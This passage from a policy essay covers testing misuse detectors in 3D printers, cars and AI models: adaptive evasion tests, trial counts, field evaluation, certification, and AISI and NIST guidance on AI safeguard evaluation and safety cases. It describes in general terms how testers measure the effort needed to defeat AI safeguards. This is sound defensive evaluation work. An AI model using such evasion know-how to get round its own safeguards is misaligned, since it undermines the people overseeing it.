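The legitimate cases should include many that resemble misuse. For printers, these would be brackets, hand drills, toy guns, and wheelchair parts. For cars, they would include tired drivers, people with eye conditions, sober drivers with drunk passengers, and drivers just below the legal limit. Testers should report results on these look-alikes separately from results on ordinary cases, because if they combine the two, they can get almost any false-positive rate by changing the proportions.

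### Testers who change their methods

Testing a detector on a fixed collection of past attempts shows how well it handles those attempts. In an adaptive test, the testers know how the safeguard works and change their attempts in response to it, as a determined misuser would. The evasion test in California's June draft used "identified design files", so a detector could have passed it and still missed an altered design.

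An adaptive test should report how much time or money testers at different skill levels need to evade the safeguard. A simple pass or fail is a poor result to report, because testers who fail may have lacked time or skill, and a safeguard that someone evades once may still stop most people. A regulator could require, for example, that people without training be unable to evade the safeguard within a day and that experts need at least a week.

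The test should count an evasion only if the misuser would get something useful from it. An altered gun file that passes the check but prints a part that doesn't fit has not defeated the safeguard. Someone has to examine or make the part lawfully to find out, which is one reason to use licensed laboratories. The laboratories should report the method privately to the developer and publish only how much money and effort it took, because publishing the method would make evasion easier for everyone else.

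Tests of car systems that detect impaired drivers should also include attempts to get around them. Few drunk drivers prepare in advance, but some would learn a simple trick from friends. Testers should find out whether a sober passenger can stand in for the driver, and how often an impaired person can start the car by trying repeatedly.

### How many trials are enough

If a detector has a false-positive rate of $p$, the chance that it makes no mistake in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, testers need enough error-free trials to make that chance no more than 5%:

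$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without an error. The table applies the formula to cars, assuming every car has the system.

| False-positive rate | Sober trips wrongly stopped each year | Error-free trials needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
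| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 227,000 | 3 million |

A demonstration on a few hundred drivers can't show that a system is ready for 227 billion trips. A test of three million trips would be large but practical, since a fleet of 3,000 cars that each made three trips a day would complete it in about 11 months. The detectors could record when they would have stopped the car, without actually stopping it. A separate breath test each time would show whether the driver was sober.

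The trips would not be fully independent, though, because each driver would make about 1,000 of them. A detector that misreads one person's face may misread it every morning. Statisticians correct for this with

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trips per driver and $\rho$ measures how alike one driver's results are. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.01, three million trips by 3,000 drivers would be worth about 270,000 independent ones. An error-free test would then support a claim of roughly one in 90,000, not one in a million. Testing more drivers is much better than testing the same drivers for longer. The same applies to printers, since a thousand versions of one bracket tell the testers little about other objects.

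Requiring a perfect score can also reject good detectors. A detector with a true rate of one false positive in two million trials, twice as good as the limit, would get through three million independent trials without a false positive only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few false positives. About 4.7 million trials with one false positive, or about 6.3 million with two, would still show a rate below one in a million.

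Testers must decide in advance when to stop testing. If they keep going until the result looks good, they will pass some detectors by luck. Stopping early can be legitimate if the statistical analysis accounts for it. The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which keeps testing AI models where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

Testing for false negatives takes fewer trials, because a partial barrier can be useful even if it misses some misuse. About 300 impaired trips without a miss would show a miss rate below 1%, and 29 would show a rate below 10%. Researchers could run these tests on a closed track, with volunteers at several alcohol levels. They would need to count misses separately at each level, because a system that catches everyone at 0.15 might miss half the drivers at 0.08.

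### Measuring harm after the launch

Laboratory tests show how often a detector is right, but not how much harm it prevents. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) counts the times that court-ordered breathalysers stopped a car from starting. After a blocked start, the driver may have waited an hour, taken a taxi or borrowed another car.

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver was over the limit, or about one death for every 10,000 of the 127 million impaired episodes. If each blocked start had prevented an average impaired trip, 5.7 million blocks would have saved roughly 560 lives. The true number could be higher, because convicted drivers may be more dangerous than average, or lower, because some may have driven another car. NHTSA considers these breathalysers proven to reduce impaired driving among people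 with convictions, but the evidence comes from studies of drivers' behaviour, which a count of blocked starts can't replace.

The best field test would activate the feature at different times in otherwise similar cars, choosing at random which go first. Researchers would then compare crashes, not blocks. Where that is impossible, they can compare the change in places with the feature to the change in places without it:

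$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{with, after}} - Y_{\text{with, before}}) - (Y_{\text{without, after}} - Y_{\text{without, before}})$$

The outcome $Y$ has to include substitutes for printed guns. If California's law reduced printed guns but people replaced them with the same number made from kits, the count of printed guns would fall even though gun crime had not. Researchers should therefore track all privately made guns, and preferably all guns used in crimes. They may need years of data. The twenty cities in Everytown's figures recovered 325 printed guns in 2024, so a 5% fall would be about 16 guns, and the count could easily vary by more than that from year to year by chance. The early effect may be no larger, because people can go on using printers they already own.

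The regulator should also publish error rates by group. Suppose a car's camera wrongly flags 1% of trips by people with a certain eye condition, who make up 1% of drivers, and never flags anyone else. The overall error rate is one in 10,000, which might pass, but a driver with the condition who makes 1,000 trips a year would be stopped ten times. Each group that might have a higher error rate needs enough trials of its own, and people who can't use the standard detector need an alternative. For printers, the groups might be schools, repair shops and makers of medical aids. For AI models, they would include security workers and biologists.

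### A date for review or repeal

Section 24220 requires NHTSA to report to Congress every year on why the technology isn't ready, but only until it issues the rule. The section doesn't require later reports on whether the technology worked. The main provisions of New York's and California's printer laws don't set a date for judging the results either. California's department may update its standards, but it doesn't have to find out whether fewer people are printing guns.

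A mandate should specify what evidence would justify keeping it and when an independent body must publish that evidence. For printers, five years after the sales ban would be a reasonable starting point, because a fair number would contain the software by then. The review should compare the harm prevented with the false positives, the cost and any new uses of the scanner. Unless these measures are chosen in advance, supporters can point to the number of blocked files and opponents to a few embarrassing mistakes.

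Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if the evidence is weak. If the requirement expires automatically, manufacturers may put off investing in the feature, and a hostile government could let the requirement lapse by failing to fund the review. If it continues automatically, a useless feature could stay in products for decades. The requirement for printer blocking should probably expire unless the evidence supports it, since its benefit is uncertain and its scanner could later be used to detect other things. If impairment detection had already passed a large trial, those who want to remove it should have to prove their case.

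### Guidance for testing AI safeguards

AI companies have no comparable federal mandate to install misuse detectors, but the guidance on testing AI safeguards is more developed than any for printers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* introduces a paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out a plan based on five principles. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve and describes how they work. It then gathers evidence that they are sufficient, including from attempts to defeat them, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

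The plan requires developers to define success before presenting their results. It also treats testing as continuous, which suits AI models because people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. But it focuses mainly on whether the safeguards stop misuse. A company could follow it carefully and still block many legitimate users, so a mandate based on it would need a separate limit on false positives.

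The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for AI, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. In the example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort it takes to defeat its safeguards, then uses a model of would-be misusers to estimate how many would give up and how much harm the rest could do. If someone later finds an easier way to defeat the safeguards, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond.

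A safety case comes closer than a list of error rates to measuring what regulators care about, because it connects how hard the feature is to evade with the harm that results. Its weak point is the estimate of how many people give up trying, because nobody has good data on this. Placing that guess between two careful measurements can make it look rigorous, so reviewers should ask how the conclusion would change if the estimate were ten times higher or lower.

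The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took comments until March 2025 on the second public draft of similar guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the practices as voluntary. The draft is broader than a test of safeguards, since it covers managing misuse risk throughout a model's development and use. It could help a company organise its work, but a buyer or a court couldn't use it to determine whether a particular filter passes.

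Printer regulators could adopt the adaptive tests and the written argument used for AI. AI regulators could adopt vehicle safety law's requirement that a standard be specific enough for developers to know what they have to achieve.

### Who should certify the results

California's law lets its Department of Justice rely on self-attestation, in which each manufacturer certifies that its own printers meet the standard. An early version of the bill was much stricter, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The state would have certified detection algorithms, and if it revoked a certification, printer makers would have had at least three months to update their models.

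Self-attestation costs little and doesn't make new products wait for an agency's review. US car makers already certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can test them afterwards. This works tolerably well for brakes and seat belts, because a defect tends to show up in crashes or complaints and the manufacturer may have to pay for a recall. But owners don't complain when a printer fails to recognise guns. The manufacturer also has a reason not to look hard for failures, since a better detector costs more and may annoy customers.

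Independent certification removes part of that incentive, but the tester needs money and expertise. The Senate's public safety committee doubted that California's Department of Justice had the technical capacity to write the standards or even judge ASTM's. NHTSA has a similar problem with staff. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency had completed 38 of 57 rules required by three transport laws and its workforce had fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January. Private laboratories could do the testing, but if manufacturers choose and pay them, a laboratory that fails too many products will lose customers.

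For printers, the sensible compromise is to certify the detector independently and let manufacturers attest to the rest. Many printer makers will probably buy their software from a few suppliers, so a laboratory would have to test only a few detectors thoroughly. Each manufacturer would then certify that it had installed an approved detector correctly, and the state would check some printers bought in shops. The state could charge suppliers a fee and choose the laboratory itself, so that suppliers could not shop around for an easy test. Certification should cover a particular version of the software, because a certificate for all versions would soon be out of date. Updates to the list of guns should need only a shorter test, so that approval does not slow them too much.

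### The cost of waiting for proof

The most serious objection to this programme is that people will die while testing continues. MADD, which considers the technology ready, points out that a breath-based design went to car makers in 2025. NHTSA replies that the breath sensors aren't ready for cars sold to the public. Both statements can be true, because a design that works in a test vehicle may still be too slow or unreliable for millions of drivers.

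If a rule is delayed by a year, the number of additional deaths would eventually approach the number the system would prevent in a year once every car had it. Few of those deaths would occur in the first year, because few cars would have the system at first, but every later stage of the change would also come a year later. If the system would prevent a tenth of the deaths in NHTSA's 2023 figures once every car had it, each year of delay would lead to about 1,200 additional deaths.

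Safety groups are also right to suspect that agencies use readiness as an excuse. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced in November 2026 that the agency had moved to postpone a different requirement, for automatic emergency braking. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticized the decision in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez quotes the group as calling the delay unnecessary, and strange at a time when the government is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars that use the same kind of braking. That objection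 is stronger than the one about impairment detection, because automatic braking already has a final rule and a defined test.

Based on NHTSA's numbers, 99.9% accuracy might be good enough, depending on what happens to the drivers who are wrongly stopped. The agency values the deaths from impaired driving in 2023 at about $165 billion. If a system prevented all of them and wrongly stopped 227 million sober trips, the benefit would be worth about $730 for each wrongful stop. If it prevented only a tenth, the benefit would be about $73. A sober driver who spends half a minute on a second check loses far less than that, but one who misses a shift or can't get a child to hospital may lose much more. These figures leave out non-fatal injuries, which would raise the benefit, and the price of the equipment, which would lower it.

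The car's response therefore deserves as much attention as the detector. A car that suspected impairment could ask the driver for a breath test before refusing to move. If the breath test wrongly failed 1% of sober drivers, the 227 million wrongful stops would become short interruptions, and the car would still refuse to move in about 2.3 million of them. The breath test isn't passive, so NHTSA would have to decide whether the law permits it as a second step.

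Requiring a useful feature too early can also destroy support for it. US cars of the 1974 model year would not start unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Seat belts saved lives, but drivers hated the system, partly because it could mistake a bag of shopping for an unbelted passenger. Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it that same year, before it could do much good.

A staged introduction would avoid some of the delay without exposing everyone to an untested detector. Safety ratings can reward car makers who try the technology voluntarily. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, planned to start giving points for impairment detection in mid-2026, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features against risky driving to the criteria for its top award by 2030. Regulators could require early systems first to record their decisions anonymously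 and then to warn drivers. The systems would prevent driving only after their false-positive rate had fallen below a published limit. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, and the warnings might stop some impaired drivers.

The amount of proof required before that last stage should depend on how many people the delay would harm and how easy a mistake would be to undo. An AI company can start using a filter against biological weapons on limited evidence, because the possible harm is enormous and the company can loosen the filter within days. Mistakes in cars are harder to undo, since a car maker may have to recall millions of vehicles to correct a faulty sensor. The case for acting before testing is weakest for printers, because printed guns are still a small share of the guns that police recover and the laws let people keep using the printers they already own.
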